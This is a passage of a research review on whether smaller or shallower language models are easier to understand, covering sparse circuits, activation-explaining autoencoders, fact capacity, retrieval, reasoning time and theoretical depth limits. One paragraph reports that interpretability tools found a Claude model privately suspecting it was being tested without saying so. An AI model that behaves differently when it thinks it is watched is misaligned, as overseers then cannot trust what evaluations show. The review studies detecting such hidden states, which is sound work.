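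In another of Drori's tests, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The examples used to search for circuits always paired people of opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The whole model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 searches, 77 produced a circuit that met the target, but many of those circuits got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong.

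Drori blames the search procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Drori also switched parts off by setting them to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Still, the results weaken the 16-fold figure as a measure of understanding, since it is only a count of parts and does not show whether they do the same job in the full model. The experiments with long lists avoid this objection because they tested predictions about the full model.

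Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. The weight counts as interpretable only if the rule also works on text not used to write it. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. In a dense model with the same design as the story model, 1.5% passed, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 0.4% did.

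Pythia-70m is tiny by current standards, with 70 million parameters, yet short rules can capture the meaning of almost none of its weights. Single weights may be the wrong unit of analysis for a dense model, but the result gives little reason to expect a small model to be readable just because it is small. Even in the best sparse model, short rules failed to capture the meaning of 85% of the remaining weights.

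### Comparing models of different sizes

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion. For each model, Venkatesh counted how many attention heads had to be switched off to do 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task. The model's family affected this count far more than its size did. For continuing repeated patterns, the count was 22 and 28 for the two larger Pythia models, and 2, 6 and 6 for the Qwen models. For recalling facts that all the models in a family knew, it was 135, 50 and 93 for the Pythia models, from smallest to largest, and one for every Qwen model.

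Venkatesh attributes this to a design in which groups of heads share some of their parameters. The two families also differ in training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the cause is uncertain. Sharing may also make the count look better than it is, because switching off one shared part disables several heads at once. The number of heads indicates where a computation happens but does not fully explain how it works.

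Guide Labs, a company that builds models to be interpretable, reports that its models get easier to interpret as they grow. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) labelled training text with more than 33,000 concepts and added a component that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts. The component slightly reduced performance, but this loss did not grow as training compute increased a thousandfold, and all the company's measures of interpretability improved. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored within about 10% of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

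This requires a much smaller sacrifice than sparse weights do, but it makes less of the model understandable. The component sits after the last layer, so it can show which concepts contributed to a prediction but not how the layers arrived at them. The company also mostly measures how well the model uses the company's own labels. By contrast, Venkatesh cites earlier work at Anthropic that found denser circuits in larger models.

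None of these comparisons varies depth alone. The larger Pythia models are both deeper and wider than the smallest, and Gao and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed when they widened their models. A shallow model has shorter chains of steps to follow, but it is unknown whether each step would be clearer. If a developer also widened the model to keep its parameter count, the added width could also affect how easy it is to understand.

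### Reading large models as they are

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and build tools to interpret it. In circuit tracing, they train a substitute for the feed-forward parts, called a transcoder, which has many more units but activates only a few at a time. They then trace which units influence which others on a given prompt. Gao and colleagues note that this has worked on commercial models for various behaviours, but does not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

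The substitute may also compute things differently from the original. Korznikov and colleagues could check this because they already knew the units in their sparse model. The transcoder's units matched the real ones at 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Depth causes a more specific problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that transcoders spanning several layers can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps, which gives the same output but leaves the serial reasoning out of the explanation. A shallower model would leave less room for this error.

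*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that describes a model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, in ordinary English. One language model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy.

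The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The tool can also pick up things that the model does not write. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

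The details are much less reliable. Zhang and Turner (2026) tested descriptions for Opus 4.6 in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* They found that claims about the text the model is reading are correct 64% of the time for the general theme, 28% for a particular person or thing, and 24% for a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens and checking them by other methods. They also edited descriptions, rebuilt the activations from them and put the change back into the model. When they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way, it worked about half the time.

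Zhang and Turner also showed that accurate rebuilding does not require true descriptions. Before the main training, the describing model learns from examples written by Claude. They trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on examples that Claude had deliberately made false. It scored 0.68 for rebuilding, against 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify the right activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that a different training signal slows the growth of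 false claims, so the problem may be partly fixable.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A smaller model would take less compute to describe, but the descriptions might be worse, because both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the model they explain. The descriptions for Opus 4.6 did better than those for two smaller Claude models on four of five tests, but the three autoencoders had different amounts of training, so the advantage may not come from size.

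## What is lost with fewer parameters or fewer layers

Making a model smaller loses something, whether or not people find it easier to understand. The clearest loss is in stored facts, because researchers can count them.

### How many facts fit in a billion parameters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented facts. They trained models from scratch only on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. No model could guess these facts from general knowledge, and the researchers could calculate how much information they contained. A choice among *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits, so a birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16 bits. The other four facts add about 31, for a total of about 47 bits per person, plus a few for the name.

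With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. The ratio was nearly the same for models of different sizes, depths and widths. At that rate, a billion parameters can store 250 megabytes, or roughly 40 million of these biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Real models probably fall well short of this. To store 2 bits per parameter, a model needed each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it stored 1 bit per parameter. Junk text reduced storage more. When the training text contained seven tokens of junk for every useful one and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they would have without the junk. Starting the useful passages with a marker of their source, such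 as a website's name, raised this to about half, because the models learned which sources were useful.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens and calculated how much the trained models would help to compress those strings. This measure counts everything that helps to predict the exact text, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts behind the sentences, which were worded in many different ways and had to be connected to the right name. Some parameters are presumably used to handle the language, which would leave fewer for the facts. Neither figure applies to every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to a different set of small transformers and got about 0.8 bits.

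Depth made little difference to how much models stored per parameter in tests by Morris and colleagues. A one-layer model stored 3.61 bits per parameter, and an eight-layer model with 15 times as many parameters stored 3.65. Limiting depth would therefore lose few stored facts, provided the developer widened the layers to keep the parameter count the same.

Tests on real facts show the same dependence on parameters. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions whose answers can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the number of parameters used per token. A cap that counted only the parameters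 used per token would therefore limit knowledge much less than one that counted them all.

The true relationship is probably less tidy than this one. Bojie Li dropped questions that a larger reference model got wrong and a smaller one got right. This was meant to remove ambiguous questions, but it also builds some dependence on size into the test. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a looser trend of the same shape across 16 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Llama models fall above the trend, and Gemma and Qwen models fall below it.

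Written reasoning does little to make up for missing knowledge. Bojie Li compared 30 pairs of models that differed in whether they reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average, but not at all on the most obscure facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without access to documents and found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. Longer reasoning also made GPT-5 mini invent more answers. Reasoning can help a model find a fact it has stored or rule out wrong answers, but it can't supply information that is in neither the parameters nor the prompt.

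### What retrieval can replace

Retrieval can supply the missing facts by using a search system to find relevant passages and add them to the prompt. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of text, then gave each model five retrieved passages per question. Retrieval raised the probability assigned to the correct answer most in small models with little training. On multiple-choice questions, however, accuracy improved more in larger models with more training. A passage can raise the probability of the correct answer without raising it above that of the alternatives, and the larger models were better at distinguishing the correct answer from the others.

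For the larger models in the study, passages from their own training text gave 72–92% of the benefit of unseen ones. Evidently these models had been trained on a good deal that they could not recall unaided. Most of the gain was also possible without a huge collection. In the median case, a store with one token per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain, which for a 3-billion-parameter model means about 3 billion tokens of documents.

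Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, is much more pessimistic. Given a passage that contained the answer, a 7-billion-parameter model answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without help. With the passages, it also got about 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. These figures exaggerate the problem because Pandey compressed the models to 4 bits per parameter, required an exact match with the expected wording, and chose passages that contained the answer's text even if they didn't answer the question. Accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. But small models also did better without retrieval in Pandey's runs with ordinary search, so developers can't assume that a small model will use a document well.

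The Gemma 4 models are more representative of current practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Web search raised the 31-billion-parameter model's score from 19.5% to 26.5%, and raised the score of a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion parameters per token from 8.7% to 17.2%. Even with search, the second model scored lower than the first did without it. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) similarly finds that small models with good retrieval come close to larger systems on answers that cite sources, but that their size still limits them on complex reasoning.

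Retrieval also works best when the question identifies what to look up, as a question about when a museum was founded does. A model checking a prescription needs some stored knowledge that two drugs might interact before it searches for the interaction.

### Which skills shrink first

Skill is harder to count than facts. Researchers first described its dependence on size with a formula for average prediction error. Singh and colleagues use the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

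*L*(*N*, *D*) = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *L*₀

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L* is the error. *L*₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. When Singh and colleagues fitted the formula to the error on correct answers, α was 0.36 for factual questions and 0.16 for common-sense ones. Cutting the parameters to a tenth therefore multiplies the first term by 2.3 for the factual questions and by 1.4 for the common-sense ones.

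Because the terms are added together, extra training text can reduce only the second. A small model with unlimited text would still have an error of *A*/*N*^α + *L*₀, and a large enough model with enough text would have a lower one. The formula is a weaker guide to usefulness, because a small rise in average error may come from slightly worse grammar or from a complete failure at long division.

Comparing models from one family is more informative because the developer trains them in similar ways. The scores below are from Google DeepMind's report, and the layer counts are from *Gemma 4 31B*, the company's online description of the largest model. All the models could reason in writing before they answered.

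| Test | 31B, 60 layers | 12B, 48 layers | 4.5B, 42 layers | 2.3B, 35 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 98.9 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 94.6 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU Pro) | 85.2 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 60.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 84.3 | 78.8 | 58.6 | 43.4 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 80.0 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 89.2 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
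| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 74.4 | 53.0 | 33.1 | 21.9 |
| Finding items in a very long text (MRCR) | 66.4 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 19.1 |
| Long jobs on a command line (Terminal Bench Hard) | 36.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The smallest model follows simple instructions nearly as well as the largest. It keeps about 70% of the largest model's score on exam questions, 42% on competition mathematics, and 8% on command-line tasks. Guessing raises its score on the science test, where each question has four options and random answers would average 25%.

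The steepest losses are on tasks that require many correct steps in a row. Suppose a command-line job takes 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 84% of the time will finish about 3%. A moderate drop in reliability per step therefore reduces the number of finished jobs twelvefold. This is a rough estimate because real jobs allow some recovery from mistakes, but it suggests why a small model can seem nearly as good as a large one in a short conversation and be almost useless as an agent.

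The models in this comparison differ somewhat in design. The two smallest have large extra lookup tables (2.3 billion is an "effective" count out of 5.1 billion parameters), and the 12B model handles images differently. More importantly, parameters and layers decrease together, so the table can't separate their effects on performance.

The family's mixture-of-experts model helps to separate the effects of size and depth. It stores 25.2 billion parameters in only 30 layers, fewer than the smallest model in the table. It scores 88.3 in competition mathematics and 82.3 in graduate-level science, close to the 60-layer model and ahead of the 48-layer one. It does much worse than the 60-layer model on very long texts (44.1) and command-line jobs (14.0). Half the layers were evidently enough for competition mathematics when the model could write out its steps. These scores don't measure how much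 it would lose if it had to answer without writing them out.

### Trading size for thinking time

At two operations per parameter per token, a 3-billion-parameter model writing 10,000 tokens and a 300-billion-parameter model writing 100 tokens each do about 60 trillion operations. The small model can take far more serial steps because it makes 100 times as many passes, one after another, while the large model has 100 times as many parameters to draw on. Which is better depends on whether the task is limited more by the number of serial steps or by the knowledge stored in the parameters.

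According to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that, for many tasks, a smaller model given more computation when answering beat a larger model that answered in a single attempt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

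Being able to check answers matters because much of the extra computation goes into trying several solutions. Programming tasks with a set of tests are ideal, because the small model can write 50 versions and the tests can identify one that works. There is no comparable test for choosing the best of 50 business plans. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore expects the exchange to favour small models on hard problems whose answers can be checked, and larger models on ambiguous or open-ended ones. It also notes that a larger model may use extra computation better, because its attempts are better and more varied.

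Large models now reason at length too, which changes the comparison. *GIM* (2026) measured how much several models gained from a higher thinking setting, on a scale where one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. From low to high, GPT-5.4 Mini gained 0.74 units, the full GPT-5.4 gained 0.62, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92, enough to turn an even chance into about 72%. Extra thinking therefore improved the two GPT models by similar amounts, with the smaller one gaining slightly more. Across models, moving from low to medium thinking helped most on spatial problems and least on constraint-satisfaction problems.

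In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, a small model did about 60% more computation than the largest one to answer the same collection of tests, and scored 13 points lower. *Qwen3.5 small models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the 9-billion-parameter model wrote about 260 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and scored 32. The largest model wrote 86 million tokens and scored 45, according to *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the small model did about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations to write its answers, and the large one about 2.9 × 10¹⁸.

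This leaves out the work of reading prompts and the extra attention operations for long texts, but counting the attention operations would probably make the small model look worse. The small model's saving is in memory. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 6 gigabytes and runs on a laptop, while the large one has to store all 397 billion parameters even though it uses few of them at a time.

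More thinking also helps only up to a point. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) made models reason for at least a set number of tokens before they could answer. In every model and dataset, accuracy did not rise steadily with this minimum, and past some point it fell. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked individual questions and found some on which further reasoning replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It compared two models of the same size, and R1-32B kept benefiting from extra reasoning for longer than s1-32B, so training must account for much of the difference. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that some models do best with their shorter attempts, even on hard problems, while others need long ones. A developer therefore can't expect a small model to match one 100 times its size just by letting it run 100 times as long.

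### Small models that match large ones

Some very small networks nonetheless beat large language models at specific tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in October 2025, has about 7 million parameters in two layers, though it isn't really shallow because it runs those layers repeatedly. It solved 45% of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test, more than several large reasoning models of the time. But it was trained on puzzles of the same kind, and can't read a question in English or do anything else. A network that needs no vocabulary or facts about the world, and only one type of reasoning, can do without most of a language model's parameters.

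General models have also improved quickly for their size. Bojie Li cites an estimate, called the Densing Law, that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, or increases tenfold in a year. In August 2026, Willison pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this 27-billion-parameter model scored one point below models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. If that index measured everything people want from a model, a cap at 27 billion parameters would have sacrificed almost no capability that month.

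Factual knowledge is the clearest exception to the Densing rate. If knowledge per parameter had grown at that rate, scores on Bojie Li's questions should have risen by about 15 points a year for models of a given size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training can make a reasoning method that works on thousands of problems more compact, but it does not reduce the number of bits needed to store a museum's founding year.

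The same split appears between successive models of one size. Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.5 4B an overall score of 27, up from 18 for the previous 4-billion-parameter version, but accuracy on the company's test of factual knowledge only went from 12.7% to 12.8%. On the questions it did not answer correctly, the new model gave a wrong answer 80% of the time instead of declining to answer. Gemma 4's smallest model has a tenth of the parameters of the older 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It scores higher in competition mathematics, 37.5 to 20.8, but lower on exam questions, 60.0 to 67.6. Only the newer Gemma model reasoned before answering, which probably accounts for some of the gain in mathematics.

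Small models can also need to generate a lot of text to score highly. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model takes 28.8 minutes per task and is particularly expensive for an open model of its size.

Even a tenfold yearly improvement would not make size irrelevant, because developers use the same methods on large models. The loss from capping size is the difference in performance between a small model and a large one built at the same time with the same methods. In the Gemma 4 family, the model with 12 billion parameters scores about 31 points higher on hard puzzles than the one with 2.3 billion, and the model with 31 billion scores about 21 points higher still.

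### What the later layers do

A developer could reduce the number of layers without reducing the number of parameters. How much this would hurt performance depends on what trained models use their layers for. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers. Each layer adds something to a token's vector, and in the second half of the model these additions became much smaller relative to the vector.

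The researchers then ran prompts with one layer skipped and recorded how the other layers' contributions changed. Skipping an early layer disturbed much of the computation that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction of the current token but barely affected what the model computed for later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers mostly refine the probabilities for the next token and do not produce intermediate results for further steps.

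The researchers tested models on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and on questions that chain together more and more facts. The harder problems did not make more use of the later layers, as they should have if the models worked through a problem layer by layer. The researchers also tried to predict the vectors inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those inside an independently trained model of 1.5 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through one model corresponded to a layer halfway through the other. The deeper model seemed to do the same computation in smaller steps.

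This would favor shallower models, but the evidence for it is limited. Most of the experiments used 10 or 20 examples per condition, and a failure to find step-by-step work does not prove that there is none. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics did use deeper layers for later steps, so transformers can learn to work this way, though training on ordinary text may do little to encourage this. Csordás and colleagues also report that among 132 open models, deeper ones performed better even after adjusting for other differences in scale.

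Removing layers gives a more direct test. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but harmed its mathematics. Later studies found the same contrast. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models and found that losing middle or deep layers sharply reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), removing even a few layers could destroy a model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning, though its scores on knowledge tests stayed stable. The damaged models repeated themselves in loops and checked their own work less.

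These results seem hard to reconcile with the idea that later layers only refine the next token. Small errors may accumulate, however. An exam answer is a single letter, while a written solution may run to 1,000 tokens. If removing layers causes an average of one fatal error per 1,000 tokens, the letter is still right 99.9% of the time, but only about 37% of the solutions are free of fatal errors. If so, reasoning suffers because it takes many tokens, even if the removed layers didn't carry out any reasoning steps. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, though loops are the kind of failure it would predict.

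Retraining does not easily repair the damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with layers removed still had weaknesses in reasoning and arithmetic after retraining on nearly 100 billion tokens. That is a lot of text for a repair, but Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many. A model built with few layers from the start could learn to fit its computation into them, so results from removing layers from a finished model probably overstate how much a limit on depth would hurt performance. Some loss would likely remain, since the 36-layer model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* consistently outperformed the 9-layer one with the same number of parameters.

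A developer might recover part of this by moving simple work out of the layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that looks up familiar short sequences of tokens in a large table. The table improved reasoning, programming and mathematics even more than recall of facts, where it would be expected to help. The early layers no longer had to assemble common phrases, which left more of the network for the harder parts of the task. The table consists of parameters and adds hardly any depth, so a developer could use it freely under a cap on layers but would have to count it under a cap on size.

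## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

Theorists ask whether any setting of the parameters would let a transformer with a given number of layers solve a problem. Removing layers from a finished model can't answer this, because it doesn't show what a shallower model could do with the best possible parameters. For some simple problems, probably no setting works once the input is long enough, and theorists can estimate how many layers a given length requires.

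### Circuits with a fixed depth

Most of this theory is about Boolean circuits, the networks of logic gates in Christiano's conjecture. Each gate takes ones and zeros as inputs and outputs a one or a zero. An AND gate, for example, outputs a one only if all its inputs are ones. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures a circuit by its size, the number of gates, and its depth, the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work at once, so depth is the number of serial steps.

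A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length *n* takes a family of circuits, one for each length. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with the same depth for every *n* and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³. The gates can have any number of inputs, and some are threshold gates, which output a one if at least a certain number of their inputs are ones. NC1 is the class of problems that a family can solve when each gate has at most two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of *n*. NC1 contains every problem in TC0, and most theorists believe it also contains others, but nobody has proved this.

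In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that a transformer answering in one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. This limit holds because threshold gates can compute each part of a layer in a fixed number of levels. In a text of *n* tokens, attention makes at most *n*² comparisons between tokens at once, and each comparison multiplies and adds a fixed number of values. The layer then adds together at most *n* weighted vectors. A longer sum would take more levels of two-input gates, but a threshold gate can count any number of inputs at once, so the number of levels stays the same. The feed-forward part does a fixed amount of arithmetic at each position. If one layer takes 30 levels of gates, 60 layers take 1,800, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

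This limit follows only if the numbers inside the model are short, because a single number of unlimited length could encode the entire text. For a text of *n* tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal allow each number a length in bits proportional to log *n*, which is enough to record a position in the text or to count tokens. A position in a text of a million tokens takes 20 bits. Real models mostly calculate with 32 bits or fewer, so the assumption is reasonable.

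### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time, *n* times. A model reads the list of swaps and must output each cup's final position.

With two cups, a shallow circuit can do this easily. Each swap undoes the one before, so only the number of swaps matters, and threshold gates can count them. With five cups, the order matters too. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves the first cup to position 3. Reversing the order of the swaps moves it to position 2.

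Following the cups one swap at a time takes *n* serial steps, so a 60-layer model that handled one swap per layer could follow at most 60 swaps. Better methods exist, but probably none works for every *n* with a fixed number of layers. The reason is a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s, which shows that sequences of cup swaps can be used to evaluate logical formulas.

Two rearrangements of the cups, X and Y, can be combined to work like an AND gate. Each may or may not happen, and the sequence is X, then Y, then undo X, then undo Y. If only one happens, undoing it puts the cups back, so they can end up out of place only if both happen. With five cups, X and Y can be chosen so that the resulting rearrangement is of the same kind as X and Y. It can then serve as an input to another AND gate, and so on without end. With four cups or fewer, every cup ends up back in place after a few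 rounds of nesting.

A similar trick gives NOT, and the two tricks together can turn any logical formula into a list of swaps that is only polynomially longer than the formula. So if a fixed-depth threshold circuit could follow every list of swaps, it could also evaluate every logical formula, and TC0 would equal NC1. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the cups for every *n* in a single pass.

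### Combining swaps in pairs

If the number of layers may grow slightly with *n*, the problem becomes manageable, because the model doesn't have to follow the swaps one after another. Each swap is a small table that gives the new position for each old position, and two consecutive tables combine into one. For example, swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves the cup in position 1 to 3, the cup in 2 to 1, and the cup in 3 to 2, and leaves the other two where they are. Combining tables does not require knowing which cup is where, so the model can combine every pair of neighbouring swaps at the same time.

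Combining in pairs turns eight swaps into four tables, then two, then one, in three rounds. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, since log₂(1,024) = 10, and a list twice as long takes only one more. Combining the 1,024 swaps takes 1,023 operations whether they are done in order or in pairs, so pairing reduces the depth but not the total work. Pairing depends on the tables staying small. Five cups can be arranged in only 120 ways, so the table for a thousand swaps is no bigger than the table for one.

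Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can carry out this method with 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,024 swaps, that is 45 layers. The result holds for every regular language, meaning every task that a device with a fixed number of states can do by reading its input once from start to end. For the cups, the states are the 120 arrangements.

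By this formula, 30 layers are enough for 64 swaps, 60 layers for 8,192, and the 93 layers of Kimi K3 for about four million. (The paper's introduction gives slightly higher limits for two other depths because it skips the rounding.) Removing four layers halves the longest list the method can handle, and halving the depth of a 60-layer model cuts that list from 8,192 swaps to 64. A cap on depth could therefore greatly limit what a model can do on this kind of task, though even a 30-layer model has enough depth for most lists that a person would write down.

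Merrill and Sabharwal also give a version that repeats the same block of eight layers once per round, with nine more layers at the end. For 1,024 swaps, it passes each token through 89 layers, about twice as many as the first version, but the same parameters work for a list of any length if the model repeats the block enough times. An earlier construction by Liu and colleagues needed different parameters for each length.

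These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 steps. Each step was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the models had to give the overall result after every step. The researchers recorded how many steps into the lists the best model of each design stayed at least 95% accurate. With the width fixed at 512, doubling that number of steps took about 4.8 more layers, slightly more than the four in the proof. On the fitted line, 12 layers reach about 55 steps and 24 layers about 310.

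### Other problems that need few layers

Some problems that look serial can also be solved by doubling. Suppose a model receives a list of direct flights between *n* airports and must determine whether a traveller can get from one given airport to another, a problem theorists call graph connectivity. Following a single route could take up to *n* − 1 flights.

Merrill and Sabharwal instead have the transformer first mark every pair of airports with a direct flight between them. It then marks every pair at most two flights apart, by checking whether some third airport links them. Each later round doubles the limit, to four flights, then eight, and so on. With 128 airports, no route needs more than 127 flights, so seven doublings are enough. Their construction uses 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers, or 32 for 128 airports.

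The construction uses few layers but needs a very long prompt. In each round, the transformer checks every combination of start, middle and end, and each check needs its own position in the text, so the prompt must include *n*³ blank tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 airports. By the formula, an 80-layer model could handle more than two billion airports, a limit the researchers call practically unbounded, but the prompt would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens. Some of the attention heads also attend to later tokens, which those in ordinary language models can't do. The result shows that connectivity needs little depth, but it doesn't give a practical way to plan journeys.

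In *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) study questions that break down into a tree of smaller questions. One example is the question of which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation. Answering it requires finding the highest mountain in each of the 50 states and then comparing their elevations. The 50 searches don't depend on one another, so a transformer can do them in parallel.

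The researchers prove that *L* − 1 layers are enough for any such tree with up to *L* levels, because one layer can answer every question on the same level. Finding the lowest of 5,000 peaks would take no more layers than finding the lowest of 50, although the model would need slightly wider vectors. They also prove that no fixed number of layers can answer every such question, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. In their construction, the model is given the shape of the tree along with the tokens. A model reading an ordinary sentence would have to work out the shape itself, which might take more layers.

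Some problems probably need far more depth than this. Merrill and Sabharwal list several, including computing the output of an arbitrary circuit and drawing every conclusion from a set of rules like "if A and B, then C". Even a depth that grew as a power of log *n* would not solve them unless parallel computers can greatly speed up every problem that ordinary computers solve efficiently, which most theorists doubt.

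Pairing fails here, probably because the tables would be too large. With the cups, a table for any stretch of swaps has five rows, one for each position. But a computer program with just 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ states. A table showing what a stretch of the program does to each state would need a row for every one of them, and combining two such tables would take far longer than running the program. If there is no shortcut, the model has to take the steps in order, and the number of layers limits the number of steps much more directly.

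### Width and blank tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that making the layers wider can't, in general, make up for a cap on depth. If the number of layers is fixed and the width grows as any polynomial in *n*, the transformer can still solve only problems in TC0. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a model with a fixed number of layers needs superpolynomial width to follow the cups for every *n*, meaning width that eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*.

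A crude method shows how width can replace depth, and how quickly it becomes impractical. Instead of combining rearrangements in pairs, a model could look up the result of several at once in a stored table. Each rearrangement is one of 120, so a table for combining *k* of them has 120^*k* rows. For 1,024 rearrangements:

| Rounds | Rearrangements combined at once | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
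| 10 | 2 | 14,400 |
| 5 | 4 | about 207 million |
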